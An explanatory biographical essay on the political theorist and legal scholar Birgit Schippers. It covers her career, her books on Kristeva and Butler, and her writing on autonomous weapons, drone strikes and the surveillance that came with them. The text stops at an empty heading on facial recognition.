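# Birgit Schippers: from feminist political theory to the ethics and law of AI

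## What did Birgit Schippers study, and where has she worked?

Birgit Schippers is a political theorist and legal scholar who works on human rights and artificial intelligence. She is Senior Lecturer in Law at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, and Strathclyde Law School's *Our People* lists her among the academic staff. She was previously Senior Lecturer in Politics at St Mary's University College Belfast. Routledge, which published a handbook of international ethics that she edited, still lists her in that post, as does the American news site Common Dreams on its author page, *Birgit Schippers*. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln gives the Strathclyde post in its entry for a newer edition of her first book.

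Her early work belongs to continental political theory, which draws on modern French and German philosophy and asks how power shapes people and concepts. She wrote books on two of its central figures, the Bulgarian-French philosopher and psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva (2011) and the American philosopher Judith Butler (2014). She later turned to technology, writing on drones and on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of her recent work concerns biometric technology, which identifies or classifies people by bodily features such as the face, voice or gait. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, stresses that people cannot easily change or hide such features. Schippers made a similar point in *Facial recognition technology*, an interview with the Northern Irish magazine agendaNi,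 where she said that a face can unlock a phone as a password does but is harder to replace.

### Degrees from Berlin and Belfast

Schippers took her first degree, a Diplom in political science, at the Freie Universität Berlin. The University of Strathclyde dates it to 13 December 1994. The Diplom was a long degree with no separate bachelor's stage, and the University of London's *Dr Birgit Schippers* treats it as equivalent to an MA.

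She earned her other qualifications at Queen's University Belfast: a PhD in politics in July 2005, a postgraduate certificate in higher education teaching in December 2007 and a Master of Laws in December 2022. Her university profiles list no posts for the more than ten years between her Berlin diploma and her doctorate. British and Irish lecturers often take the teaching certificate early in a first permanent job, so she was probably already teaching by 2007, though the profiles list no employer for that year.

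Schippers wrote her doctoral thesis at Queen's, in contemporary feminist theory. In her profile for an Irish directory of women commentators, Women on Air's *Birgit Schippers*, she wrote that both of her monographs build on it. Her profiles don't give the thesis title, so those two books are the best guide to its contents. Her supervisor was the political theorist Moya Lloyd. St Mary's University College's *Research Newsletter Issue 10* (2014) lists Lloyd at Loughborough University, but that was her affiliation at the time of the newsletter, not where Schippers took her degree. Schippers first read Butler during the doctorate, starting with *Gender Trouble*, which she said "made feminism exciting". Her link with Lloyd lasted, and in March 2016 she chaired a panel on the politics of claiming human rights, with Lloyd among the speakers, at the Political Studies Association's conference in Brighton.

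### A politics post in a teacher training college

St Mary's is an unusual place for a specialist in Kristeva and Butler. It is a small Catholic college on the Falls Road in west Belfast that dates from 1900 and still mainly trains teachers. It receives public money but governs itself. According to St Mary's University College (2024), it cannot grant its own degrees, so Queen's validates its programmes and awards its students' degrees.

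From 1948 students could combine university study at Queen's with professional training at St Mary's, and in 1968 St Mary's became a Recognised College of the university. A memorandum of agreement in 1998 left the college in charge of its own government and finances. The Privy Council, which controls university titles in the United Kingdom, then redesignated it as a university college. The two institutions have revised the agreement several times and most recently renewed it on 16 January 2025, after Schippers had left. St Mary's University College (2025) described itself at the time as "a college of Queen's University".

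The college had room for a political theorist because it had widened its teaching. Around the college's centenary, Times Higher Education reported that St Mary's was adding a BA in liberal arts and hoped to attract students from both sides of Northern Ireland's sectarian divide. The degree started in 2000. Schippers taught human rights, global justice and international ethics, which fit a liberal arts course far better than a teaching qualification.

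The arrangement with Queen's also makes Schippers's affiliations easy to confuse. St Mary's recruits its own academic staff, but they are "Recognised Teachers" of Queen's and may use its facilities. St Mary's employed Schippers, but she held a Queen's doctorate, taught on degrees that Queen's awarded and was a visiting fellow there for a time.

The college's *Research Newsletter Issue 02* (2011) announced the Kristeva book, based on research funded by the British Academy, and reported a paper she had given in Budapest that January on Kristeva's idea of Europe. *Research Newsletter Issue 05* (2012) called her "a political theorist at the College". In March 2013 she gave the keynote at the spring conference of the Society for Women in Philosophy Ireland, at University College Dublin (*Research Newsletter Issue 08*, 2013). The lecture's title referred to violence, ethical responsibility and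 "the social ontology of the human", roughly the question of how social relations make someone count as human.

She did much of her later work at St Mary's through its Centre for Global Justice, a small research group the college set up as part of its research strategy for 2014 to 2017. In September 2014 she won a grant from the Northern Ireland Community Relations Council for two public lectures at that year's Human Rights Festival. *Research Newsletter Issue 11* (2015) names the speakers as Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and Louise Mallinder of Ulster University, an expert on amnesty laws. In the summer of 2016 she and two colleagues, Gerard McCann and Angela Vaupel, brought the Global Studies Association's annual conference to the college. That November she helped organise a two-day conference at Queen's on rights in diverse societies, which the college reported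 in *Research Newsletter Issue 15* (2017).

### Two visiting fellowships

Between those two conferences, Schippers went back to Berlin as a visiting research fellow at Humboldt University's Centre for Transdisciplinary Gender Studies. She spent July and August 2016 there working on a project called *Posthumanist Challenges to Human Rights*, according to *Research Newsletter Issue 14* (2016). Posthumanism is a family of theories that question the sharp line between humans and animals or machines, and the idea of one universal "human". Schippers asked whether such theories allow a new understanding of human rights, and she proposed to test this partly on recent changes in transgender and intersex rights. The project had little to do with computers at that stage, but she returned to its central question, who or what counts as the human in human rights, in her work on AI.

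The other fellowship was at the Senator George J. Mitchell Institute for Global Peace, Security and Justice, a research institute at Queen's. None of her biographies gives its dates, but it overlapped with the St Mary's post, since Routledge and Common Dreams list the two together. She also signed newspaper-style articles as a fellow of the institute rather than as a member of the college. A reprint of her *Facial recognition*, which first appeared on the academic news site The Conversation, lists only the Mitchell Institute fellowship. In February 2020 she gave a talk at the institute on AI and the future of human rights. *Research Newsletter Issue 21* (2020) describes the talk as an attempt to apply posthumanist ideas to that subject, so by then she had applied the Berlin project to technology.

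Neither her university profiles nor the college's newsletters mention a degree or post at Ulster University. Her only recorded contacts with the university are that she spoke at a 2012 conference it hosted in Belfast and invited Mallinder to lecture in 2014.

### When did she move to Strathclyde?

Her profiles give no start or end date for the St Mary's post, and dated documents only narrow the range of possible dates. The earliest one that mentions her at the college is the newsletter for January to April 2011. That was only the second issue, so it is poor evidence of when she arrived, and she may well have been there for some years already.

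An agendaNi interview still introduced Schippers as Senior Lecturer in Politics at St Mary's in mid-2020. The interview is undated, but it mentions that IBM "has just announced" its departure from the facial recognition business, which happened in June 2020. The earliest firm date for her at Strathclyde is 1 October 2023, when a doctoral training centre began work with her as one of its investigators. She moved sometime between those dates.

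Strathclyde's own records do not further narrow down when she joined. The university's database includes work from before then. It lists *Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge to Human Rights* (2020), a public lecture at a Belfast festival on 31 July 2020, under "Law", although she had been a politics lecturer at St Mary's only weeks earlier. For the training centre, the research portal's October date is more reliable than the earlier date of January 2023 on her staff page, the University of Strathclyde's *Dr Birgit Schippers*, because that page gives "Jan" as the start and end month of every project, whatever the real month was.

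### From politics to law

Schippers's law degree from Queen's, dated December 2022, falls within the same three years, but she had turned to AI before she had a law degree or a job in a law school. At the college's staff research event in September 2019, she spoke about automated decision-making as a threat to human rights. In her Women on Air profile, which she wrote while still at St Mary's, she described AI as central to her research and mentioned a book in progress on human rights in the age of AI.

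Her profiles give no reason why she then took the degree, but a reasonable guess is that her questions had become legal ones. She now describes herself as working "at the intersection of law, ethics, and critical political theory", and one of her three stated research questions is how to design rules for AI that are ethically sound and lawful. Unlike writing about Butler's idea of the human, proposing rules for police cameras is hard to do without knowing data protection law.

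At Strathclyde, Schippers teaches "Internet Law" to honours undergraduates and runs two postgraduate modules, "Human Rights and Digital Technologies" and "Regulating Technology". Human rights is the only subject she has taught in both jobs.

The university is funding the Strathclyde Centre for Doctoral Training in Human Rights-based Decision-Making with £132,000 of its own money up to March 2027, and Schippers is one of six co-investigators. She also leads research on what she and her colleagues call spatial open-source intelligence, which means satellite images and other publicly available data collected from above. Lawyers can use these as evidence of human rights abuses, especially where investigators cannot reach the site or the witnesses, but false or doctored material can discredit genuine evidence. An initial project in 2025, funded from a Wellcome Trust award to the university, aimed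 to write standards of good practice for lawyers and engineers. A doctoral studentship on the same problem, which she supervises with Annalisa Riccardi, runs from October 2026 to March 2030.

Outside Strathclyde, she has been an external examiner at Brunel Law School in London since 1 September 2024, checking the school's marking and standards. Since March 2026 she has also sat on the advisory committee of a transatlantic project to draft principles for governing biometrics.

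She held a visiting research fellowship in 2026 at the University of London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, with a project on biometric technologies and "critical lawyering". The university lists the term as 1 February 2026 to 30 April 2025. The end year is presumably a typo for 2026, which would make the fellowship three months long.

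## What do her books on Julia Kristeva and Judith Butler argue?

In both of her monographs, Schippers makes the case for a famous theorist's later work. Many feminists reject Kristeva, the subject of *Julia Kristeva and Feminist Thought* (2011). Butler, the subject of *The Political Philosophy of Judith Butler* (2014), has many feminist admirers but is famous mostly for early books on gender.

### Why many feminists distrust Kristeva

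Kristeva, born in 1941, is a literary theorist and psychoanalyst who made her career in Paris. According to the Library of Living Philosophers' *Julia Kristeva*, she has written some 30 books and in 2004 won the first Holberg Prize, which the Norwegian government created because the human sciences have no Nobel. In 2008 she founded a prize for women's freedom named after Simone de Beauvoir.

Kristeva has nevertheless kept her distance from feminism. Schippers opens her *Introduction* with Kristeva's remark "I don't consider myself a theorist of feminism" and another in which Kristeva says she writes about exceptional individuals partly to dissociate herself from feminism "as a mass movement". In *Alasia Nuti Reviews Birgit Schippers' Julia Kristeva and Feminist Thought*, Nuti (2012) notes that Kristeva has elsewhere gone as far as calling feminism "totalitarian".

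Feminists also object to Kristeva's extensive writing on motherhood and the maternal body because they fear it ties women to a fixed feminine nature. Tina Chanter (1998), in *Kristeva and feminism*, reports that many saw Kristeva's attempt to bring the body back into feminism as a threat to equality. Sylvie Gambaudo, in *Kristeva, Ethics and Intellectual Practice*, treats sexual difference as the theme that connects most of Kristeva's work, and finds in it a critique of the politics of equality and diversity. According to *Review of Kristeva* (2011), in the Journal of Gender Studies, critics have called her politics conservative, homophobic, Eurocentric, individualistic or, at best, naive.

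Other feminists found much to use in Kristeva's work. In *Kristeva and Feminism*, Kelly Oliver (1998) names Kristeva's attention to the body, her account of the mother's role in the early formation of the self, and her idea of abjection. Abjection is the process by which people cast off whatever disgusts or shames them to keep a clean sense of who they are. Oliver and others apply the idea to whole societies to help explain why a majority treats some groups as dirty or contaminating.

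Accounts differ on how opinion of Kristeva was changing. Chanter writes that English-speaking feminists began to give her a fairer hearing in the 1990s, once critics had learned enough psychoanalysis and linguistics to follow her. The Journal of Gender Studies reviewer describes 25 years of growing hostility. Both could be right if specialists came to view Kristeva more favourably while other readers grew more hostile. Schippers noticed a similar split. In *Corporeal Ethics*, the third chapter of her book, she finds it "somewhat puzzling" that Kristeva scholars prize Kristeva's ethics while feminist ethicists in general neglect it.

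### A quarrel inside feminism

Schippers (2011) argues that feminists disagree about Kristeva largely because of wider disagreements among themselves. She writes that understanding the dispute requires placing Kristeva along the "fissures and fault lines which run through feminism" and examining the philosophical commitments of her critics.

Kristeva holds that nobody's identity is ever finished, because bodily drives and unconscious wishes keep disturbing it. Schippers calls this "fluid subjectivity". A feminist who wants women to organise as women needs a fairly stable idea of what a woman is, so she will find the theory unhelpful. So will a feminist who thinks psychoanalysis is bad science.

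Butler's response to Kristeva is harder to explain. Like Kristeva, Butler denies that identity is fixed, yet *Gender Trouble* contains a well-known attack on Kristeva, which Nuti finds surprising. Schippers's thesis can account for the attack if feminists are divided over more than one question. Butler and Kristeva disagree about the maternal body, which Kristeva treats as a source of meaning older than social norms and Butler regards as a product of those norms.

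Schippers argues that Kristeva has something to offer a feminism that already accepts fluid subjectivity and distrusts identity politics (politics built on membership of a group). This claim is easier to defend than one about feminism as a whole, but a feminist who rejects both ideas gets little from it.

### Revolt, genius and freedom

Schippers bases her case mainly on what Kristeva wrote from the 1990s onwards. The second chapter, *Crisis, Revolt, Intimacy*, traces how Kristeva's thought developed up to that work. Early on, Kristeva thought that the energy of political revolution had moved into language and art. In the 1980s she wrote about abjection, love and melancholia as symptoms of individual crisis. Later she described a crisis of Western societies in which people are losing the ability to put their experience into words and images.

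Kristeva's answer to this crisis is revolt, by which she mainly means inwardly questioning whatever forbids or commands. She writes that people become "autonomous and free" by confronting an obstacle or a law. Some commentators complain that this intimate revolt replaces politics. Schippers replies that "crisis" and "critique" share a root, and that Kristeva's habit of criticism could make feminism a critical project that attends to the small-scale politics of bodies and selves.

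Kristeva wrote three books on female genius, about the philosopher Hannah Arendt, the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein and the novelist Colette. The Kristeva scholar Sara Beardsworth had complained that Kristeva's works of the 1980s offered art and therapy as responses to crisis without showing how people make a life. She found that account in the trilogy, where Kristeva ties living to storytelling. Still, the choice of women looks elitist, and Schippers grants in *The Singularity of Genius* that these are "no ordinary lives". The theme of female genius goes back to what Kristeva called her "feminist years", when she gave an essay the deliberately ungrammatical title "Unes femmes", roughly "some a-woman", to preserve each woman's uniqueness within the plural.

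Schippers's last chapter, on freedom, has a question mark in its title, which suggests doubt. According to the abstract of *Corporeal Ethics*, she is broadly sympathetic to Kristeva's attempt to base an ethics on the body, difference and forgiveness, but concedes that it "does not translate easily into feminist political efficacy".

Nuti, then a master's student at the London School of Economics, admired the analysis but thought Schippers had claimed too much. Kristeva accuses feminists of flattening differences between women, and Nuti argues that Schippers does the same by making a feminist resource of someone who refuses to be called a feminist. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Nuti herself allows that feminists may borrow from thinkers outside the movement, citing Arendt and Beauvoir as precedents, and Schippers acknowledges Kristeva's refusals on the first page.

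Nuti's other complaint has more force, because feminism is a movement for changing relations between men and women, and a thinker who distrusts collective action can't help much with that. The Journal of Gender Studies reviewer, who covers Schippers's book together with S. K. Keltner's *Kristeva: Thresholds*, suggests a partial defence by placing both books in the gap between "politics", meaning policy and party struggle, and "the political", meaning the argument over what a community is in the first place. Kristeva is useful for thinking about the political, but Nuti was asking about politics, and Schippers had already conceded that Kristeva can't help much there.

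The same reviewer found "compelling readings" in the two books and, in some cases, creative "over-readings". The philosopher Alison Stone makes a similar point more kindly in an endorsement that Akademibokhandeln reprints, saying that Schippers reads Kristeva "against the grain" as a feminist philosopher.

### Butler's turn to war

Butler's *Gender Trouble* (1990) introduced the idea that gender is performative: people produce it by repeating acts that social norms prescribe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Butler began to write about war. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Livability* (2016), *Precarious Life*, the first of Butler's books on war, argues that the attacks exposed Americans' vulnerability and could have reminded them how far they depend on people in other countries. Instead, it argues, the violent response made some lives more precarious and cast them as lives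 that nobody could see as injured.

Butler developed the argument in *Frames of War* (2009), and Schippers's review of that book is her fullest discussion of the argument outside the monograph. In this argument, precariousness is the condition of everyone with a body, because anyone can be hurt and everyone relies on others to survive. Precarity is the greater share of danger that political and social arrangements impose on some people. A life is grievable if others would recognise its end as a loss. Frames are the structures of interpretation, in news photographs for instance, through which people come to see some lives as grievable and others as hardly lives at all.

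*Frames of War* is closer to Butler's work on gender than it looks. Schippers points to Butler's earlier idea that people can disavow same-sex love so completely that they have "never loved" and so "never lost". *Frames of War* applies the same double denial to whole populations: if no one recognised them as living, no one can count them as lost. Butler made a similar link in *We Are Worldless Without One Another*, an interview with The Other Journal, saying that the work on gender and on public protest both concern political expression through the body.

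### One civilian death, judged twice

To see the difference this makes, suppose an air strike in Afghanistan kills an insurgent commander and the shopkeeper who lives next door. The usual test is whether the attackers aimed at a military target, and whether they expected civilian harm that was excessive for the advantage they stood to gain. If the planners decide that one bystander's death is not excessive, the shopkeeper's death is regrettable but permitted.

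Butler's question comes before the proportionality test. To compare harm with advantage, somebody has to decide how much the shopkeeper's life counts, and frames influence that decision. If the planners and the public at home already see the people of that village as part of the war, another death there counts for little, and almost any advantage will outweigh it. One way to check is to ask whether the same planners would have ordered the strike if the neighbour had been a visiting citizen of their own country. If not, their verdict on proportionality depended on whom they recognised as fully human.

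The officials and editors who taught the public whom to mourn now share responsibility for the death with the people who planned the strike. It doesn't follow that the strike was unlawful, or that no strike could ever be justified. Butler, borrowing from the anthropologist Talal Asad, also asks why a suicide bombing horrifies Western audiences more than a state's violence does.

### The five chapters

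In *The Political Philosophy of Judith Butler*, Schippers applies these ideas to five subjects. According to the publisher's summary on WorldCat, she "expounds and advocates" Butler's challenge to the paired opposites of modern political thought, and her cases include Iraq, Afghanistan and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Her earlier, shorter pieces on Butler discuss all five subjects and are the best guide to her views on them.

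Schippers begins with subject formation, the process by which social norms and power make someone a recognisable person. She accepts Butler's account of how people can resist the power that makes them what they are. Norms survive only because people repeat them, and people can change what norms mean by repeating them wrongly or subversively. People also depend on others from the start. In her endorsement on Routledge's page, Moya Lloyd lists the concepts Schippers uses for this dependence, including relationality and "ekstasis", which literally means standing outside oneself.

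The second chapter concerns the category of the human, which Butler treats as a norm with a history. Schippers's clearest example in the review is the photographs from Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, where American guards posed Muslim prisoners in sexually humiliating positions. The pictures recorded the abuse, but Butler argues that they also displayed a masculine Western subject beside people shown as less than fully human. Viewers can reject that framing and read the same image as evidence against the guards.

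Schippers agrees with most of this but sees a problem in its foundations, because it is unclear where the precariousness everyone shares by nature ends and the precariousness politics imposes on some people begins. She doubts that Butler's "social ontology", an account of existence as entirely social, would satisfy the critics. Lloyd, in *Towards a Cultural Politics of Vulnerability*, similarly argues that Butler treats every claim about what exists as open to dispute while relying on some of these claims without acknowledging it.

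Her third subject is what she calls the paradox of violence. Butler holds that norms do violence to people in the course of forming them, which makes it hard to see how anyone could act non-violently. Butler rejects non-violence as an absolute principle and proposes that people take responsibility for the violence in their own make-up and repeat the norms behind it differently. Schippers found this incomplete. *Violence, affect and ethics* (2015), her chapter in Lloyd's collection *Butler and Ethics*, argues that Butler explains why people should respond ethically to others but not why they should feel disposed to. In the invented air strike, a newspaper reader could accept that the shopkeeper's life mattered as much as any other and still turn the page. This is probably Schippers's best objection to Butler, because the theory of grievability is about what people feel.

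On religion, the subject of the fourth chapter, Butler and Schippers both question the idea that secular modernity is neutral. In her review, Schippers retells the story of Dutch immigration officials who allegedly showed applicants for citizenship a photograph of two men kissing and took their reaction as a sign of whether they were modern or, in effect, too Muslim. Butler supports gay rights but objects to using them as a test for citizenship. Schippers thinks the argument counts against feminists who have allied themselves with conservatives on such questions. She praises Butler for refusing to ask whether multiculturalism is bad for women, because the question already sets the two against each other.

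In *Parting Ways* (2012), Butler criticises Zionism from within Jewish thought. *Post-secular Messianism Against the Law* (2016) explains that Butler finds an idea of "sacred life" in the mystical side of Walter Benjamin's writing and makes it the centre of an ethics of non-violent resistance. This ethics doesn't depend on group identity. Following Arendt, Butler also argues that nobody may choose with whom to share the earth, which would mean that neither Israelis nor Palestinians could claim a right to live without the other.

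The final chapter is about the state. Butler sees the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan as attempts by Western states to prove their own sovereignty by breaking that of other states, and considers them futile because no state can make itself invulnerable. In *Judith Butler, radical democracy and micro-politics* (2008), Schippers had criticized Butler for giving up on the state as a place where democratic change can happen. She argued that Butler put too much hope in "talking back" and in changed bodily practices, and overlooked both the weight of numbers in a democracy and the many groups in civil society that oppose equality.

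By 2014 Schippers was defending Butler's project as a whole, though she phrased the chapter's title, "Undoing the State?", as a question. Her earlier complaint is hard to dismiss, because the detainees at Guantánamo needed courts as well as a public able to mourn them, and Schippers's own later work is largely about what legislators and judges should do.

### Is Butler an international political philosopher?

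More broadly, Schippers argues that Butler's work belongs to "international political philosophy", an emerging field that treats war, borders and obligations to strangers as philosophical problems. Butler starts from bodies that depend on one another across borders, rather than from states and their rights, as writers on these matters usually do. Schippers considers this a contribution to the field in its own right. In her review of *Frames of War* she had left open whether Butler would ever matter as much to political theory generally as to feminism, but in the monograph she argues that Butler should.

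The three scholars whose praise Routledge prints agree with Schippers. Samuel Chambers suggests that nobody before Schippers had given Butler's later work serious attention in its own right, and Terrell Carver calls Butler a "key reference point" for the study of global politics. These endorsements come from sympathetic readers. Lloyd supervised Schippers's doctorate, and Chambers and Carver had published a book on Butler as a political thinker in 2008.

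Adriana Zaharijević is more cautious in the *Introduction* to her own study of Butler. She lists Schippers's definition among several attempts to place Butler, but says Butler resists them all, quoting the remark "I am sure I do not have 'a conception of the political'". The remark is evidence against crediting Butler with a finished theory of international politics, but Schippers's claim doesn't need one. It holds as long as the question of whose death counts as a loss changes how people judge a war.

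## How did her work turn to drones and autonomous weapons?

Butler asked whose deaths count as a loss. After her book on Butler, Schippers took up a related question about who the "human" in human rights is. She began with gender and animals, and by mid-2018 she was writing about killer robots.

### The "human" in human rights

People have human rights simply because they are human, so who has these rights depends on who counts as human. Posthumanists argue that philosophers and lawmakers modelled the supposedly universal human on one kind of person, typically a white European man. The French revolutionaries declared the rights of "man" in 1789, but France did not give women the vote until 1944. *Posthuman Feminist Theory* (2016) combines this criticism with a criticism of ranking humans above all other animals. Planet Politics' *Will human rights save the Anthropos from the Anthropocene?*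 applies both criticisms to climate change, and argues that talk of a universal humanity hides how unequally people share power, responsibility and vulnerability.

In *Posthumanist Challenges to Human Rights*, the abstract for the project she took to Berlin, Schippers lists the same complaints and adds the prospect of a technologically "enhanced" humanity. She planned to ask how the theory and practice of human rights should respond, and then to study what feminists had made of posthumanist ideas, especially about the body. The abstract mentions no technology other than human enhancement.

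The complaints have different implications for human rights. Someone who thinks the law's idea of a human leaves out women or transgender people can ask for a broader idea, but human rights, however broad, are less useful to someone who objects to putting humans above animals at all. Treating the word "human" with suspicion also carries a practical danger, because it may weaken the plainest argument against torturing a prisoner, which is that the prisoner is a human being.

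Schippers (2018) took up the problem in "Towards a Posthumanist Conception of Human Rights?", a chapter in *Critical Perspectives on Human Rights*, a collection she edited. It directly follows Moya Lloyd's chapter on rethinking the human in human rights. The title suggests that she wanted to revise human rights rather than abandon them, though the question mark leaves some doubt about whether this can be done. The publisher similarly describes the collection's contributors as examining the "regulatory, disciplinary, and exclusionary effects" of human rights without giving up on their "transformative potential".

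A judgment from April 2017, in an area of law that Schippers had planned to study, helps to show what those phrases mean. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against France for refusing to change the sex on transgender people's papers unless they had treatment that would very probably make them sterile. The applicants used human rights to change their position, which is the transformative part. But the court also allowed states to demand a psychiatric diagnosis first, so people could still have to fit an official description before claiming the right.

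### From animals to robots

The titles of Schippers's talks show fairly closely when her subject changed. In April 2017 she gave a keynote on vulnerability, freedom and the critique of human rights, which was still close to Butler's concerns. That December she spoke on "more-than-human rights". On 2 July 2018 she was speaking on "Human rights and the computational turn", a month after publishing an online article, *Security in the age of killer robots* (2018). She had therefore moved on to computing before the posthumanism chapter came out that autumn.

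Her interest in weapons may go back further. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist she brought to Belfast in 2014, had already been campaigning against autonomous weapons for years.

Besides terms about robots, the keywords of the 2018 article include "law enforcement situations", "civil and political liberties" and "constitutional rights". These three are unusual because most of the international debate is about war, where the law is different. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, whereas police may kill only as a last resort to protect life. A machine built to follow the wartime rule would kill people whom police may not, so a weapon that is arguably lawful in war could still be unlawful on a city street. The keywords suggest that Schippers was already thinking about what armed robots would mean for people at home.

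In early 2019 St Mary's gave Schippers £750 to attend a Geneva meeting of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The grant ran from January to May, so she probably went to the March session, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in a message, called such machines "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and asked states to prohibit them.

Those talks were due to reach a decision point in November 2026, when the expert group had to report to a review conference of the UN's conventional weapons treaty. The group was still debating when researchers from the Stockholm institute SIPRI attended in September 2025. The treaty works by consensus, as the Carnegie Council explains, so a single state can block new rules even if nearly all the others want them.

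### What is known of her chapter on autonomous weapons?

Schippers's main academic work on the subject came out in June 2020, in *The Routledge Handbook to Rethinking Ethics in International Relations*. She edited the 27-chapter book and wrote its introduction and chapter 22, "Autonomous Weapons Systems and Ethics in International Relations". The chapter is in a part on technology that also covers border controls, mass surveillance and the use of big data in aid work. Thomas Gregory wrote the preceding chapter, on drones.

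Routledge gives the chapter's title and its place in the book but doesn't summarize its argument, so we can't tell from this whether Schippers takes a position on a ban or how she defines these weapons. The abstract of her introduction shows that she had kept her posthumanist interests. She describes ethics as encounters with others "across time, space, and across species", and says that the book offers a chance to do ethics in international relations "differently".

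According to *Applying AI on the Battlefield* (Reichberg and Syse, 2021), a prominent argument for autonomous weapons in the wider debate is that robots directed by AI have an advantage over human soldiers. Supporters usually mean that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge. Opponents often reply that only a human should decide to kill a person, because a machine can't understand what it is doing and nobody can punish it for a mistake.

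That reply is awkward for a posthumanist because it relies on the sharp line between humans and machines that posthumanism questions. A critic can instead object to how a weapon that selects its own targets sorts people into those it may attack and those it may not, asking who drew up the categories and whom they put at risk. This objection doesn't depend on human decision-makers having a special dignity. It also applies to weapons with a human crew, and Schippers used it that way when she wrote about drones.

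Schippers also endorsed Bode and Huelss's book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, praising its "fresh and original perspective". Bode and Huelss argue that autonomy in weapons is already here. In a later article, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) gave the example of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. Armies were reportedly using more of them while the UN talks stalled. Schippers's brief endorsement shows that she was following the debate after her own chapter appeared, but it doesn't commit her to the book's argument.

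### Has she written about gender and autonomous weapons?

None of Schippers's listed publications is a feminist account of autonomous weapons, although her first two books might lead readers to expect one. Gender is not among the nine keywords of the 2018 article or in the title of the handbook chapter. Her University of Strathclyde profile lists later work on gender and AI, but that work concerns employment and legal policy. The profile also describes her current research as building on her earlier work on the ethics of autonomous weapons and "the geopolitics of drone use", without mentioning gender in connection with either.

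Schippers has not published this argument about weapons herself, but others have. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Chandler (2021) warns that developers build a narrow picture of the human into military AI when they let some people stand for everyone in the training data. This can harm men as well as women. Armies tend to assume that men of fighting age are fighters, so software may fail to recognise male civilians. Chandler wants governments to suspend or ban military AI that could worsen gender-based harm. Her distrust of a neutral "human" is close to posthumanism. *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) describes a meeting of 36 experts convened by DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance. Its examples include a system that mistakes young men for fighters because they carry guns to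 hunt or attend a ceremony, and one that misses civilians because it doesn't recognise their dialect. Most of the discussion was about gender analysis as a way to help armies obey the laws of war. Some speakers worried that this would make weapons that ought to be illegal seem respectable, and the report acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the necessary safeguards are possible.

### The death of Mamana Bibi

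Much more is known about Schippers's view of drones. She set it out in *Drone Justice* (2021), a chapter in *The Pre-Crime Society*, a collection on attempts to stop crimes before they happen. The publisher's summary includes the opening pages and the main argument.

The chapter opens with a family from North Waziristan, a part of Pakistan on the Afghan border. On 24 October 2012 Mamana Bibi was gathering okra with her grandchildren Zubair and Nabila when a drone strike killed her and injured both children. A year later her son, Rafiq ur Rehman, took the two children to Washington to tell Congress what had happened. Only five members came. The family's lawyer could not travel with them because the United States had denied him a visa.

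Schippers calls what happened to the family a form of justice, though one without a charge or trial. This justice depends on what she calls a "scopic regime", an organised way of seeing in which analysts watch people from above and compare what they see with their idea of a terrorist. Anyone they identify as a terrorist target becomes "killable". The argument is close to Butler's about frames and grievable lives, but Schippers ties hers to particular equipment and procedures. One of these is the disposition matrix, the American government's database of terrorist suspects, which she uses to explain the word "Kill" in her subtitle, "Kill, Surveil, Govern".

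### Are drones more precise?

The main defence of drones is that they spare civilians. Responsible Science's *Lethal autonomous drones* (2019), which is critical of drones, reports that governments frequently describe drone attacks as precision strikes that reduce civilian casualties. This defence has some merit, because a drone can watch a house for hours and wait until the children have left, while the crew of a fast jet may have only minutes. In North Waziristan, one alternative to drone strikes was an offensive like the Pakistani army's in 2014, which drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

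*Drones as Techno-legal Assemblages* (Smith 2022) reports that American drone strikes had killed at least 8,858 people since 2002, including at least 910 civilians and 283 children. On those minimum figures, about one in ten of the dead was a civilian. This doesn't refute the defence of drones, which compares them with other weapons, because the figures don't show how many civilians other weapons would have killed in the same places.

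Schippers's argument is more damaging, because precision only describes where a missile lands. Identifying the person there as a fighter depends on the way of seeing that she criticises. If analysts mistake a grandmother picking okra for a militant, a more accurate missile only makes her death more certain. The casualty figures depend on similar judgments, since somebody had to decide which of the dead were civilians.

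The comparison also assumes that the attack would have happened anyway. Drone crews work far from the battlefield at little risk to themselves, so a government can order strikes that it would never have risked a pilot to carry out. Smith notes that American strikes spread from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The defence is much weaker where nobody would have attacked without drones than where a drone replaces a bomber in an ongoing war.

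### From Waziristan to the pandemic

Schippers also worries that drones watch people and change how they behave, which perfect accuracy would not prevent. Zubair told his audience in Washington that he had come to prefer grey skies, because drones did not fly in them. Schippers takes the phrase "living under drones" from a 2012 report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University. The clinics found that some people in Waziristan were afraid to go to funerals, where a crowd might attract a strike, and that some parents kept their children home from school. These people changed their behaviour without being ordered to, which is roughly what Schippers means by "govern". She uses the word as the French philosopher Michel Foucault did, to include all the ways of shaping people's conduct short of direct force.

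She thinks that fascination with the aircraft hides much of this. Films such as *Eye in the Sky* present the drone as an all-seeing weapon over a distant battlefield, and studies that look only at its military use have a similar flaw. Schippers starts from the geographer Derek Gregory's advice to look past the machine to the wider "matrix of military violence" around it. She goes further than Gregory, arguing that military habits of surveillance and control "seep into the realm of domestic life".

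Her furthest example is the COVID pandemic, when governments used drones to manage the life and health of their own populations. In a well-known British case that fits her description, Derbyshire police used a drone in March 2020 to film people walking in the Peak District, then published the footage to discourage others from travelling there. The police wanted to protect public health and threatened nobody's life, but they still used drone footage to judge who was out of place and to change how others behaved.

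Schippers's claim is about practices, so this supports her only weakly if just the aircraft pass from the army to the police. A mountain rescue team that uses a drone to look for a lost walker has not become military. Her argument is more convincing where the police watch a whole population to pick out suspects, as analysts did in Waziristan. Filming a demonstration to find out who attended is much closer to that than filming hikers, and demonstrations became central to her work on facial recognition.

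## What does she say about facial recognition, democracy and AI law?

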